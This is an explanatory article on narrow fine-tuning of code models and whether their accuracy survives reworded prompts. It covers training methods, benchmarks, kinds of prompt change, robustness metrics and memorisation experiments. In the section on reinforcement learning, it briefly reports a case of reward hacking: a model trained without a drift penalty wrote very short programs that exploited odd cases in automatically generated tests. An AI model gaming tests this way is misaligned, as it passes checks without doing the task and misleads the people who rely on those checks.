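# Narrow fine-tuning of code models and the loss of accuracy on reworded tasks

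## What is narrow fine-tuning, and when do two prompts state the same task?

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs from a description, usually in English. Narrow fine-tuning is a late stage of training in which the tasks closely resemble one another because they share a source, a type or a prompt template. The model usually gets better at tasks of that kind, but the improvement may not last when the same tasks are reworded. Some experiments have found large losses of accuracy and others almost none, and much of the disagreement comes from what the experimenters changed in the prompt.

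### How a code model learns

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues studied Google models whose pretraining data contained 2.97 billion documents. Only about 13.8 million of those were web pages containing code, yet the largest model could already write many short Python programs when its prompt included a few solved examples.

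Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues from there on a smaller set of prompts, each with a reference answer. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defines it, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise a loss over all N pairs of prompt and answer:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) - \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x_2) - \dots - \log p_\theta(y_N \mid x_N).$$

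Here $x_1$ is the first prompt, $y_1$ is its reference answer, and $p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1)$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. A model produces its answer token by token, so the log-probability of the answer is a sum over its tokens. In standard SFT, every token of the reference counts, as *CODEBLOCK* (2026) explains. If the reference ends in `return l * b` and the model gives a higher probability to `return b * l`, the loss goes up even though both lines compute the same number. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) objects that such training rewards a model for code that resembles the reference, when programmers want code that runs.

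Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't use the reference answer. The model writes programs, a sandbox runs them on unit tests (short checks that a function returns the right value for a given input), and training makes the high-scoring programs more likely. The score can be a plain pass or fail, as in the method that *CodeScaler* (2026) describes, or the share of tests passed, which *CodeForge-MA* combines with the supervised loss. Either way, `b * l` now scores the same as `l * b`. But tests are incomplete, and *CodeForge-MA* reports that without a penalty for drifting too far in training, its model began writing very short programs that exploited odd cases in the automatically generated tests.

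Developers usually run the stages in this order, as does the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), but an experimenter can apply SFT or RL alone. Both stages use whatever prompts the people who assembled the training set wrote. Neither objective includes a term for reworded versions of the same task.

### What makes a training set narrow

Fine-tuning can also be broad. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex, an early code model, by fine-tuning GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories. This code had no single author, task or template. Further training on a narrower set of correct standalone functions produced Codex-S. This set was closer in form to the test, which also consisted of standalone functions, and the share of test problems solved in a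 single try rose from 28.8% to 37.7%.

Austin and colleagues' fine-tuning was narrower still. They first fine-tuned on 374 short Python tasks for only 100 steps, which raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points for most model sizes. In another experiment, they used 19,209 mathematical word problems in a fixed format, with the numbers from each problem listed at the end as n0, n1, etc. The largest model's accuracy rose from 33.4% with a few examples in the prompt to 83.8% after fine-tuning. The 1,883 test problems had the same format as the training problems, so the experiment didn't measure how accurate the model would be on word problems without that list of numbers.

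A training set can be varied in its tasks but narrow in how its prompts are written. The 374 tasks come from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of 974 that Austin and colleagues commissioned from crowdworkers. Of 100 that they sampled, 58% were mathematical, 43% involved lists and 19% involved strings, with some tasks in more than one category. The prompts vary much less. Most consist of one sentence in the form "Write a function to …", followed by three tests that the code has to pass.

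### Prompt formats and pass@1

HumanEval, the test that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, has 164 hand-written problems. Each prompt is the start of a Python function, with a signature (the function's name and arguments) followed by a docstring (a description written inside the function). For the function `incr_list`, the docstring is "Return list with elements incremented by 1", plus two worked examples. The model then writes the body of the function.

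BigCodeBench, a later benchmark of 1,140 tasks that use popular Python libraries, has two formats for every task. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, describe a "complete" version, a long docstring with parameter types and usage examples, and an "instruct" version, which condenses it into something a person might type. Models score lower on the instruct version, which leaves out parameter definitions, guidance on errors and worked examples. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) relates the drop to this missing detail. Having less information makes the task harder, so the lower scores may not be an effect of wording. Conversely, when Austin and colleagues clarified vague MBPP prompts and fixed odd function signatures, their model's score rose from 63% to 79% on 100 problems that exist in both editions.

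On all three benchmarks unit tests decide whether a program is correct. HumanEval has 7.7 per problem on average and BigCodeBench 5.6. MBPP has three, and a stricter edition, MBPP+, keeps 378 of the tasks with roughly 35 times as many tests. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all the tests. Because a model that samples its answers can succeed once and fail the next time, Chen and colleagues drew $n$ programs per task (200 in their case), counted the $c$ that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes as

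$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

When $k = 1$, the bracketed term equals $c/n$. The largest Codex model passed `incr_list` with probability 0.9, a second problem with 0.17 and a third with 0.005, so its pass@1 on those three would be about 0.36.

The tests run on the program and do not use the prompt, so an experimenter can reword the prompt and score the new answers with the same tests. But if the new prompt no longer describes the original task, the tests cannot detect the mistake, and the result looks like a failure of the model.

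### Four ways to change a prompt

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, had GPT-4o produce three new versions of each MBPP+ task. The table shows one of their examples, the area of a rectangle, and adds an interface change to their three versions.

| Version | Prompt | Correct program | Does the program change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Write a function to find the area of a rectangle." | `return l * b` | |
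| Text noise | "wrITE a fUnCTIon T0 fnid teh area oF A R3cT4nglE." | `return l * b` | No |
| Rewording | "Create a function that calculates the area of a rectangle." | `return l * b` | No |
| Interface change | The original sentence as a docstring under `def rectangleArea(l, b):` | `return l * b` | Only the function's name |
| Semantic rewrite | The original sentence, with the perimeter and one side as the inputs | `return side * (perimeter / 2 - side)` | Yes |

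Text noise covers typos, scrambled letters and stray capitals that leave the original sentence recoverable. Rewording gives a clean sentence in different words. An interface change alters the template around the task, the names in it or the required output format. For instance, *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) switched function names between styles, from `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`. The computation stays the same, but the tests must call the function by its new name.

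The semantic rewrite keeps nearly all of the original wording, but the old answer is now wrong. For a 3 by 5 rectangle, the function receives the perimeter, 16, and one side, 3. It should compute the other side as 16/2 − 3 = 5 and return 15. The original program would multiply its two inputs and return 48.

A single average over all four kinds of change would therefore be almost useless. A model that produced `l * b` for anything resembling a rectangle question would pass the noisy, reworded and renamed versions and fail only the semantic rewrite, while a model that could respond only to the exact original sentence would fail all four.

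The literature's terms for these changes are confusing. Zhang and colleagues call text noise "mutation" and the semantic rewrite "code rewriting", a term that is easy to mistake for rewording. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes by size into character, word and sentence level. Typos are character-level changes, while most rewording is at the word or sentence level.

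Rewording a prompt without changing the task is also harder than it sounds. "Give back the list in order" could mean returning the list in its original order, though Liu and colleagues regard it as a harmless rewording of "return the sorted list" for a human reader. ReCode swaps in dictionary synonyms automatically, and one of its sample prompts replaces "string" with "chain", a word programmers don't use for a piece of text. Human annotators judged that over 90% of ReCode's altered prompts kept their meaning, but the rest could account for a few points of lost accuracy with no fault in the model.

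A model can fail on a reworded prompt even when worked examples make the task clear. Wang and colleagues gave InCoder-6B two prompts for a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list differ, with the same worked examples in each. The model wrote the correct comparison, `==`, for the original wording but `!=` for the paraphrase. InCoder was a general code model that had not been narrowly fine-tuned on such tasks, so some sensitivity to wording exists before narrow fine-tuning.

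Semantic rewrites have a weakness too, because the new task may be harder than the original. For a later edition of their paper, Zhang and colleagues had four experienced Python programmers compare the difficulty of the two. The programmers rated 91% of the MBPP+ rewrites and 79% of the BigCodeBench rewrites as similar in difficulty to the originals, and the rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier.

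### Trained tasks and held-out tasks

A reworded task may be based on one in the fine-tuning data (a trained task) or on one from the same source that the experimenter left out of that data (a held-out task). The two test different things and are easy to confuse.

In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 226 MBPP+ tasks and kept 57 for validation. They had variants of every task but report variant scores only for the 226 training tasks. Training ran for up to 120 passes over the data. By the end, the model had been trained on each answer many times, so its score on the variants measures whether it can still produce a familiar answer when the question looks unfamiliar. Only held-out tasks can show whether its general skill at such tasks has come to depend on the usual phrasing. In the later edition, Zhang and colleagues trained on four fifths of BigCodeBench and tested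 on the held-out fifth, but they used semantic rewrites, which change the correct program.

A fine-tuned model can do much worse on new tasks than on its training tasks and still be hardly affected by rewording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 90% of its training tasks and 50% of held-out ones, and that rewording lowers each score by one point. Now suppose a second model starts with the same scores, but rewording lowers them to 89% on the training tasks and 35% on the held-out tasks. An experimenter who reworded only the training tasks would see a one-point drop and call the second model robust.

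### How users write

People who use coding assistants write differently from benchmark authors. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared 718 requests from real users with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that draw on bug reports and feature requests for real software projects. They classed 87% of the users' requests as casual and 94% of the benchmark statements as formal. About half of the users gave commands, while 89% of the benchmark statements relied on declarative sentences. Of the users' requests, 88% contained the problem itself and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark statements.

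The requests come from a dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected from open-source developers for *SWE-chat* (2026). It has grown to almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts. The developers chose to have their sessions logged in public, and Baumann and colleagues warn that such early adopters may not be typical. *NLPerturbator* (2024) asked programmers directly which variations in a prompt seemed natural and likely to occur in practice. It received 57 replies and excluded five from people who had never used a language model to generate code.

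A short, casual message differs from a benchmark prompt in both its style and the amount of information it gives, and only the change in style counts as rewording. When Kim and colleagues varied style and information separately, leaving out some kinds of information clearly lowered the success rate, while changing only the style had small effects that differed between models.

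## How is the effect of rewording measured?

Experimenters measure how much a model depends on wording by giving it the same tasks twice, once as written and once reworded, and comparing the two scores. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to make sure that only the wording changed and to choose among several summary numbers that can lead to opposite conclusions.

### From a set of tasks to a rewording gap

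The experimenter starts with tasks that have unit tests, notes which of them were in the fine-tuning data, and then rewords the tasks. In ReCode, Wang and colleagues use a rule-based program that swaps in dictionary synonyms, changes the tense, or translates the description into German and back. In *Brittlebench*, a framework for testing how sensitive models are to changes in the prompt, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question. One changed the vocabulary, another changed the sentence structure, and the last was unrestricted.

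The description in a coding prompt may include names that are also used in the program, and rewording should not change them. Wang and colleagues parse the code first and leave function, variable and type names alone. Otherwise, a random edit could turn "Create a list a[][]" into "Create a list [a][]".

Someone then checks that each new prompt still describes the old task. Finally, the model answers both versions under the same settings, and the same tests score both sets of programs. If $P_{\text{orig}}$ is pass@1 on the original prompts and $P_{\text{rew}}$ is pass@1 on the reworded ones, then

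$$\text{rewording gap} = P_{\text{orig}} - P_{\text{rew}}, \qquad \text{relative degradation} = \frac{P_{\text{orig}} - P_{\text{rew}}}{P_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Take an invented example. A model solves 140 of 200 tasks as written and 128 of them when reworded. Its pass@1 falls from 70% to 64%, so the rewording gap is 6 percentage points and the relative degradation is 6/70, or 8.6%. Sorting the tasks by both results gives more detail:

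| | Solved when reworded | Failed when reworded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved as written | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Failed as written | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The loss of 12 tasks is a net figure. With the new wording, the model failed 20 tasks that it had solved before and solved 8 that it had failed, so the results differed on 28 tasks.

### Comparing pairs

Could a split of 20 to 8 be luck? The usual tool is McNemar's test, which Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, applied to HumanEval+, an edition of HumanEval with many more tests per problem. The test ignores the 172 tasks on which both versions had the same result. If rewording made no difference on average, each of the other 28 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The exact form of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a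 paper on a Yiddish language model, sets out, therefore needs only the binomial distribution. In 28 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 turns up 3.6% of the time. Jadhav and colleagues give the common approximation, with $b$ losses and $c$ gains:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(20-8)^2}{28} \approx 5.1,$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 2.3%.

A net loss of 12 tasks can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many tasks the model lost and gained. If it lost 12 and gained none, chance would produce a result this lopsided about once in 2,000 trials. If it lost 60 and gained 48, chance would do so nearly 30% of the time.

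Pairing the scores by task gives the 6-point gap a standard error of 2.6 points. If the experimenter treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and a gap of 6 would be unremarkable. Pairing lowers the standard error because hard tasks tend to be hard in both versions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Even so, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 point to 11. With 200 tasks, the experimenter can be fairly confident that there is a loss but knows little about its size.

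Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty in benchmark results. Data noise comes from which tasks happened to be sampled, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same task. Averaging over many answers per task reduces prediction noise, but data noise remains unless there are more tasks. For two typical models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points, a paired one about 8, and a paired one with averaging 2 to 4. Comparing two wordings on one model is similar, so a 3-point gap on HumanEval, from one answer per prompt, is weak evidence that the rewording changed the model's accuracy.

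### Worst-case measures

Average accuracy can hide unreliability. If each of five rewordings breaks a different tenth of the tasks, every rewording costs a model only 10 points, yet half of the tasks fail under some wording. Wang and colleagues designed ReCode's measures for such cases. They make $s$ altered versions of each prompt, usually five, and count a task as solved only if the model solves every one of them. With one answer per prompt and $N$ tasks, the three measures are

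$$\text{Robust Pass}_s = \frac{\text{tasks solved in all } s \text{ versions}}{N},$$

$$\text{Robust Drop}_s = \frac{\text{pass@1} - \text{Robust Pass}_s}{\text{pass@1}},$$

$$\text{Robust Relative}_s = \frac{\text{lost} + \text{gained}}{N}.$$

A task is lost if the model solves it as written but fails at least one reworded version, and gained if the model fails it as written but solves at least one reworded version. When the model gives $n$ answers to each prompt, Wang and colleagues keep the formula for pass@k but replace $c$, the number of correct answers, with the number of rounds in which the answers to all $s$ versions were correct.

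The invented example has one rewording per task, so $s = 1$. Robust Pass is then the 64% on reworded prompts, and Robust Drop is the relative degradation of 8.6%. Robust Relative is 28/200, or 14%, because it adds the gains to the losses, while the gap subtracts the gains from the losses.

The standard becomes stricter as $s$ increases. A model that solves a task 90% of the time, whatever the wording, solves all of five versions only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), so it would appear to suffer from rewording when it is only slightly unreliable. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. But a worst-case drop over five versions still differs from an average drop over one, so the two should never be reported in the same table column.

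ReCode's summary scores are stricter still. To count as robust to changes in the docstring, a model has to solve a task in all five versions of all ten transformations. Four of the ten are text noise, so the result is no measure of rewording alone. These are the HumanEval scores of three older models:

| Model | pass@1 as written | Robust Pass (higher is better) | Robust Drop (lower is better) | Robust Relative (lower is better) |
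|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B, Python edition | 23.2% | 12.2% | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| CodeGen-16B, Python edition | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58.0% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | 12.2% | 3.7% | 70.0% | 11.0% |

A different model does best on each measure. The largest model solves the most tasks in every version, but only narrowly, and it loses a larger share of its original successes than the 2B model does. GPT-J does best on Robust Relative mainly because it solves so few tasks in any version. A model that solved nothing would get 0% on that measure, the best possible score. Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting all three measures, but readers also need pass@1.

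Romanou and colleagues measure instability in another way. They record a 1 or a 0 for every task under every version of its prompt and split the variance of those results into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ reflects tasks that are consistently easy or hard for the model, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ reflects changes of result within a task. Their brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ as a share of the total. In the invented example it would be 0.035 out of 0.221, or 16%. If the model had lost 14 tasks and gained 14, there would be no accuracy gap, but the brittleness score would be almost the same (17%). A high score therefore means that results change with the prompt, not necessarily that accuracy falls. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues found scores of roughly one half for most of the open-weight models and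 above one quarter for the commercial ones. These figures cover typos, padding and added instructions as well as paraphrases.

They also report the largest drop within each group of changes. The word-level group contains six kinds of change and the paraphrasing group three. The largest of six noisy numbers tends to exceed the largest of three, so part of the difference between the groups may come from their unequal sizes.

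*Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) estimates the smallest change to a task description that would make a model's program wrong, so a larger margin means a more robust model. In tests on four early models, including Codex, this margin was smaller for complex tasks and for advanced topics such as multi-threading. If this pattern holds, two models' losses of accuracy on reworded tasks are comparable only when the tasks are equally difficult.

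### Before and after fine-tuning

A large gap in a fine-tuned model does not show that fine-tuning caused it. InCoder, as ReCode's example of `==` and `!=` showed, was already sensitive to a paraphrase without any narrow fine-tuning. An experimenter who wants to know what the training did needs four scores: the model before and after fine-tuning, each on the original and the reworded prompts. The effect on the gap is then

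$$\left(P^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{orig}} - P^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{rew}}\right) - \left(P^{\text{base}}_{\text{orig}} - P^{\text{base}}_{\text{rew}}\right).$$

Even with all four scores, the answer can depend on the measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rewording lowers the base model's accuracy from 20% to 16% and the tuned model's from 60% to 54%. The tuned model loses more percentage points (6 versus 4) but a smaller share of its original accuracy (10% versus 20%).

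| | As written | Reworded | Rewording gap | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 16% | 4 points | 20% |
| Tuned model | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 10% |

The gap grew by half after fine-tuning, but the relative degradation halved. Rewording lowers the odds of success (solved tasks divided by failed ones) by 24% for the base model and 22% for the tuned one, so the two models hardly differ on this third measure.

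The gap measures how many more requests out of 100 will fail when users choose their own words. Relative degradation better reflects how much of a skill survives rewording, but it can be large for a weak base model even when only a few tasks are lost, because those tasks are a large fraction of a small score. Either measure should be read alongside the scores themselves, since fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy on both wordings. The tuned model solves 54% of the reworded tasks, compared with 16% for the base model.

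The tuned model solves many tasks that the base model could not, and it may barely solve some of them. If it fails those tasks when they are reworded, the gap between its accuracy on the original and reworded tasks will grow even though the old skills are as robust as before. One remedy is to compare the two models only on tasks that both solve as written. This comparison needs fresh answers to the original wording, because some of the selected tasks will have been solved by luck, and the models would fail a few of them on a second attempt even with the same wording.

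Fine-tuning is also partly random. Sida Wang counts the random seed and the number of training steps among the sources of prediction noise. A single tuned model with a gap 2 points larger than its base model's is therefore weak evidence about narrow training in general, and several runs with different seeds would provide stronger evidence.

### When the rewording is at fault

A rewording can lose information. One MBPP task that Wang and colleagues use as an illustration is to find all the words in a string that are "at least 4 characters long". If a careless paraphrase changed this to "the four-letter words", a model that followed it faithfully would fail the original tests.

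A few such errors can account for much of the measured drop. If 5% of the rewordings in the 200-task example, or 10 tasks, were faulty in this way, the model would have solved about 7 of them at its usual rate of 70%. Losing those 7 would account for 3.5 of the 6 points.

Automatic checks of reworded text have limits. Wang and colleagues compared original and altered text using sentence embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that a program can calculate their similarity. The average similarity was 0.93 for docstrings, on a scale where 1 means identical. But the function names `interperse` and `intErpErse`, which differ only in capitals, scored 0.21. The score could also stay high when a small phrase such as "at least" is lost. Wang and colleagues consider human judgement more reliable.

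Romanou and colleagues had three annotators, and GPT-5 on a larger sample, judge whether a changed question still had the same answer and all the information needed to reach it. They concentrated on typos, deleted function words, and merged or split words, where damage seemed most likely. GPT-5 found five failures in 2,400 cases, caused by changes to phrases like "greater than" and by the deletion of words like "of" and "to" that related one quantity to another. The annotators also rated paraphrases from 1 to 5, including some deliberately bad ones added to test whether they would notice. About 98% of the ratings for GPT-4o's own paraphrases were 4 or 5. These checks covered multiple-choice questions, and the requirements in a programming task may be easier to damage.

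The opposite danger is that rewording makes the task easier. When GPT-4o paraphrased the multiple-choice questions, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 64.7% to around 67%. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points, though GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, lost up to 5.7. Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the generally small losses. Models may be robust to paraphrase, or a language model may rewrite questions in a standard style that is easier for other language models to answer. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, so a small gap on machine-written paraphrases is weaker evidence of robustness than the same gap on paraphrases by people.

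### Unstable, rejected and garbled answers

Sampling noise can look like an effect of rewording. If a model solves a task 70% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will give different results 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$). Running the original prompt more than once controls for this by showing how many results change without any rewording. Romanou and colleagues had only one run per prompt, so they treat their estimate of $V_{\text{prompt}}$ as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt.

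Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't entirely stop a model from writing different programs for the same prompt. Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) used this setting in *Code Roulette*, and Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku each still produced noticeably different programs.

In *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson put each question to a model several times and calculate three scores: the share of all answers that are correct, the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and the share with only correct answers. A question that a model gets right four times out of five contributes 0.8, 1 and 0 respectively. The scores show whether a model cannot do a task or does it unreliably. Their benchmark, Turbulence, varies the numbers in a question, for example by asking for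 the sum of the even integers between positions 1 and 8 of a list, then between two other positions. These are semantic rewrites, but the same three scores would also work well in a rewording experiment.

Sometimes a scoring program rejects a correct answer because its format is wrong. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) tested eight models on sorting news items into four categories and replying in JSON, a structured text format. Qwen2.5-7B gave valid JSON in 98.6% of its replies to the original instructions, but in only 31.2% of its replies to one paraphrase. It still chose the same category as before 94% of the time. Repeated runs of the original prompt were very stable, so the paraphrase almost certainly caused the change, and it affected the format of the replies far more than the choice of category.

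Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was only half a point when another language model judged the answers by their meaning. On mathematics problems, where the ordinary scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, the two scoring methods gave about equally stable results.

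Unit tests resemble that mathematics scorer, since they accept any program that returns the right values. The weak point for code is the step before the tests, when a script extracts the program from the model's reply. Jadhav and colleagues had some models return their code inside JSON, where line breaks sometimes came out with an extra escape character. Left uncorrected, this error brought pass rates close to zero. Their script repaired such replies and recorded how it had extracted each program, which let them separate format failures from reasoning failures. Broken format is a real failure if another program has to read the reply, but a single pass rate does not distinguish it from a wrong algorithm.

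A related problem is that models can copy noise from the prompt into their programs. Romanou and colleagues report the largest drops in this literature and attribute them to this copying. On HumanEval, word-level noise reduced Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models wrote lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, where the logic is intact but Python cannot run the code because there are spaces inside the names. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems with numerical answers, the same kind of noise lowered the two models' scores by 15 and 3 points, respectively.

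Even the scores without noise look odd. Codex-S reached 37.7% in 2021, and one would expect a far more recent 32-billion-parameter model to do better. The evaluation may have marked correct programs as wrong even before noise was added. Even if the scores are correct, the text noise also changed names in the code, so the result is not evidence about paraphrase.

### Similar programs and correct programs

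Some experiments compare the programs' code instead of running it. Paleyes and colleagues used a measure called TSED to compare the programs that a model wrote for original and altered prompts. TSED represents each program as a tree of its grammatical parts and calculates how much editing would turn one tree into the other. A score of 1 means the structures are identical, and 0 means they are completely different.

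This measures consistency, not correctness, as Paleyes and colleagues state. A model that wrote the same wrong program for every wording would get a perfect score. In the rectangle task, `b * l` differs in structure from `l * b` but is just as correct, while `l + b` changes only one operator and is wrong.

Paleyes and colleagues gave four models 20 well-known exercises from the programming site LeetCode, 20 recent ones, and 22 open-ended tasks of their own. When the prompts were altered, the similarity between answers fell least on the old exercises, which the models had probably seen in training. Paleyes and colleagues suggest that the models recognised those exercises from faint cues. If so, their apparent robustness came partly from memory. On the open-ended tasks, similarity was only about 0.7 even between answers to the same unaltered prompt. There are many good ways to write a small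 game, so a different program doesn't show that the model misunderstood the request.

Consistency matters to people who review and maintain the code, and similarity scores work for tasks that have no tests. Similarity scores can also help measure memorisation. Zhang and colleagues' Harmful Memorization Index combines similarity to the old solution with the loss of accuracy on a semantic rewrite. High similarity is a bad sign here because the rewrite makes the old solution wrong.

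## What happens when the tasks a model was trained on are reworded?

A model trained often enough on the same few hundred tasks will memorize many of the answers. It can still answer correctly when the questions are reworded, even though it has seen each one in only one form. In the most direct experiment on code, the tuned models kept almost all of their new accuracy when the wording changed but lost most of it when the meaning changed. In a second experiment, which restated the tasks much more heavily, the gains disappeared.

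### Fine-tuning on 226 tasks

The rectangle example comes from the first experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 226 MBPP+ tasks. This training did not include GPT-4o's variants of the tasks. The table gives Qwen's pass@1 in percent and the rewording gap in percentage points.

| Passes over the data | Trained tasks, original wording | Reworded | Rewording gap | Text noise | Semantic rewrites | Validation tasks |
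|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5 | 62.8 | −1.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 | 56.1 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 0.4 | 56.6 | 36.7 | 56.1 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 0.9 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 47.4 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 86.7 | 1.4 | 80.1 | 41.6 | 50.9 |
| 60 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 1.7 | 84.1 | 42.9 | 45.6 |
| 120 | 94.7 | 95.1 | −0.4 | 86.3 | 44.7 | 52.6 |

The gap after 60 passes is four tasks out of 226. The largest gap in the run, 3.1 points after 50 passes, is seven tasks. Before training, Qwen did slightly better on GPT-4o's wording than on the original, so the gap grew by 3 points over 60 passes. Most of that increase had disappeared by the end of the run. Llama's gap rose from −1.8 points before training to a maximum of 2.2 after 40 passes, and finished at 0.9.

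Qwen's score on the reworded tasks rose by 29.7 points from about 62.8%, compared with a rise of 32.7 points on the original wording. About nine tenths of the gain therefore carried over, so Qwen had not tied each answer to one exact sentence. Its scores on the validation tasks and the semantic rewrites did not rise, so it had not become a better programmer in general. The most likely explanation is that it had memorised solutions and could retrieve most of them from a paraphrase. For example, "Create a function that calculates the area of a rectangle" still mentions an area and a rectangle, and those words are probably almost enough for a model trained on `return l * b` 60 times to produce it.

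*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, 2025) reports that test material leaked into the pretraining data of large language models for code inflated their scores only if inputs and outputs leaked together as pairs. Inputs alone or outputs alone had no effect. Such a model therefore seems to store a link from question to answer, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment that link persisted when the question was paraphrased.

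Fine-tuning also raised Qwen's score on prompts with text noise by 36.8 points, more than it raised the score on the original prompts, so the gap between the two shrank from 14.2 points to 10.1. Zhang and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that the model relies more on memory than on comprehension. But the gap was larger before fine-tuning, so what remains is poor evidence of any effect of fine-tuning.

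The effect of training on other tasks is less clear than the 60-pass row suggests. Qwen solved 32 of the 57 validation tasks before training and 26 after 60 passes, but that was its lowest score at any checkpoint, and it ended the run at 30. Llama fell much further, from 20 tasks to 8 after 20 passes and 4 after 40, then recovered slightly to 6 by the end. Memorisation alone may not explain Llama's decline. After 20 passes it solved slightly fewer of its own training tasks than before (39.3%, down from 40.7%), and its score on the semantic rewrites had dropped from 42.0% to 19.0%, which suggests that the training settings damaged the model.

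### The memorization score

Zhang and colleagues summarise each model with a single number. Their published values match, almost exactly, the average loss of accuracy over the three kinds of variant plus a term for copying:

$$\text{Mem} = \frac{(A - A_{\text{reworded}}) + (A - A_{\text{noisy}}) + (A - A_{\text{rewritten}})}{3} + \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}}).$$

$A$ is accuracy on the original training tasks. $S_{\text{old}}$ is the average similarity between the programs the model writes for the semantic rewrites and the old solutions, which are now wrong. $S_{\text{new}}$ is the same programs' average similarity to the new, correct solutions. Both measures compare syntax trees. Before training, Qwen's programs were closer to the new solutions (0.230) than to the old ones (0.157), so the copying term was zero and the score was 0.100. After 60 passes, similarity was 0.279 to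 the new solutions and 0.612 to the old ones, and the score was 0.544.

Rewording accounts for about 0.006 of the memorization score of 0.544. The copying term contributes 0.333, the semantic rewrites 0.171 and the noise 0.034. This model scored high on memorization even though paraphrasing barely affected it, so the score is not a reliable measure of sensitivity to wording.

The copying term is the most persuasive part. After training, Qwen's programs were much closer to the old reference solutions but hardly any closer to the new ones. If Qwen had only picked up the style of the reference solutions, its programs should have moved closer to both sets, because GPT-4o derived the new solutions from the old. The accuracy part is harder to interpret. Qwen solved 100 of the 226 semantic rewrites before training and 97 after 60 passes, so the widening gap between its scores on the originals and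 the rewrites comes almost entirely from the originals.

Not every failure on a semantic rewrite is a case of recall. In the rectangle task that gives the perimeter and one side as inputs, the fine-tuned model returned `(perimeter - 2*side) * side`, which omits the step of halving the difference. For a 3 by 5 rectangle, this gives 30 instead of 15. Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of memorisation, but the untuned model made the same mistake, which looks more like an algebra error than a copy of `l * b`.

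### Four attempted remedies

To keep the score down, Zhang and colleagues then tried SFT on the semantic rewrites, alone or mixed half and half with the originals. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, with the original material as the rejected answer. In the last method, "problem translation", a second model restated each problem and pointed out differences from the original. Accuracies are again in percent.

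| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Original wording | Reworded | Text noise | Semantic rewrites | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 61.5 | 62.8 | 47.3 | 44.2 | 0.100 |
| SFT on semantic rewrites | 68.6 | 66.8 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 0.204 |
| SFT on a half-and-half mixture | 54.4 | 52.7 | 43.8 | 40.3 | 0.354 |
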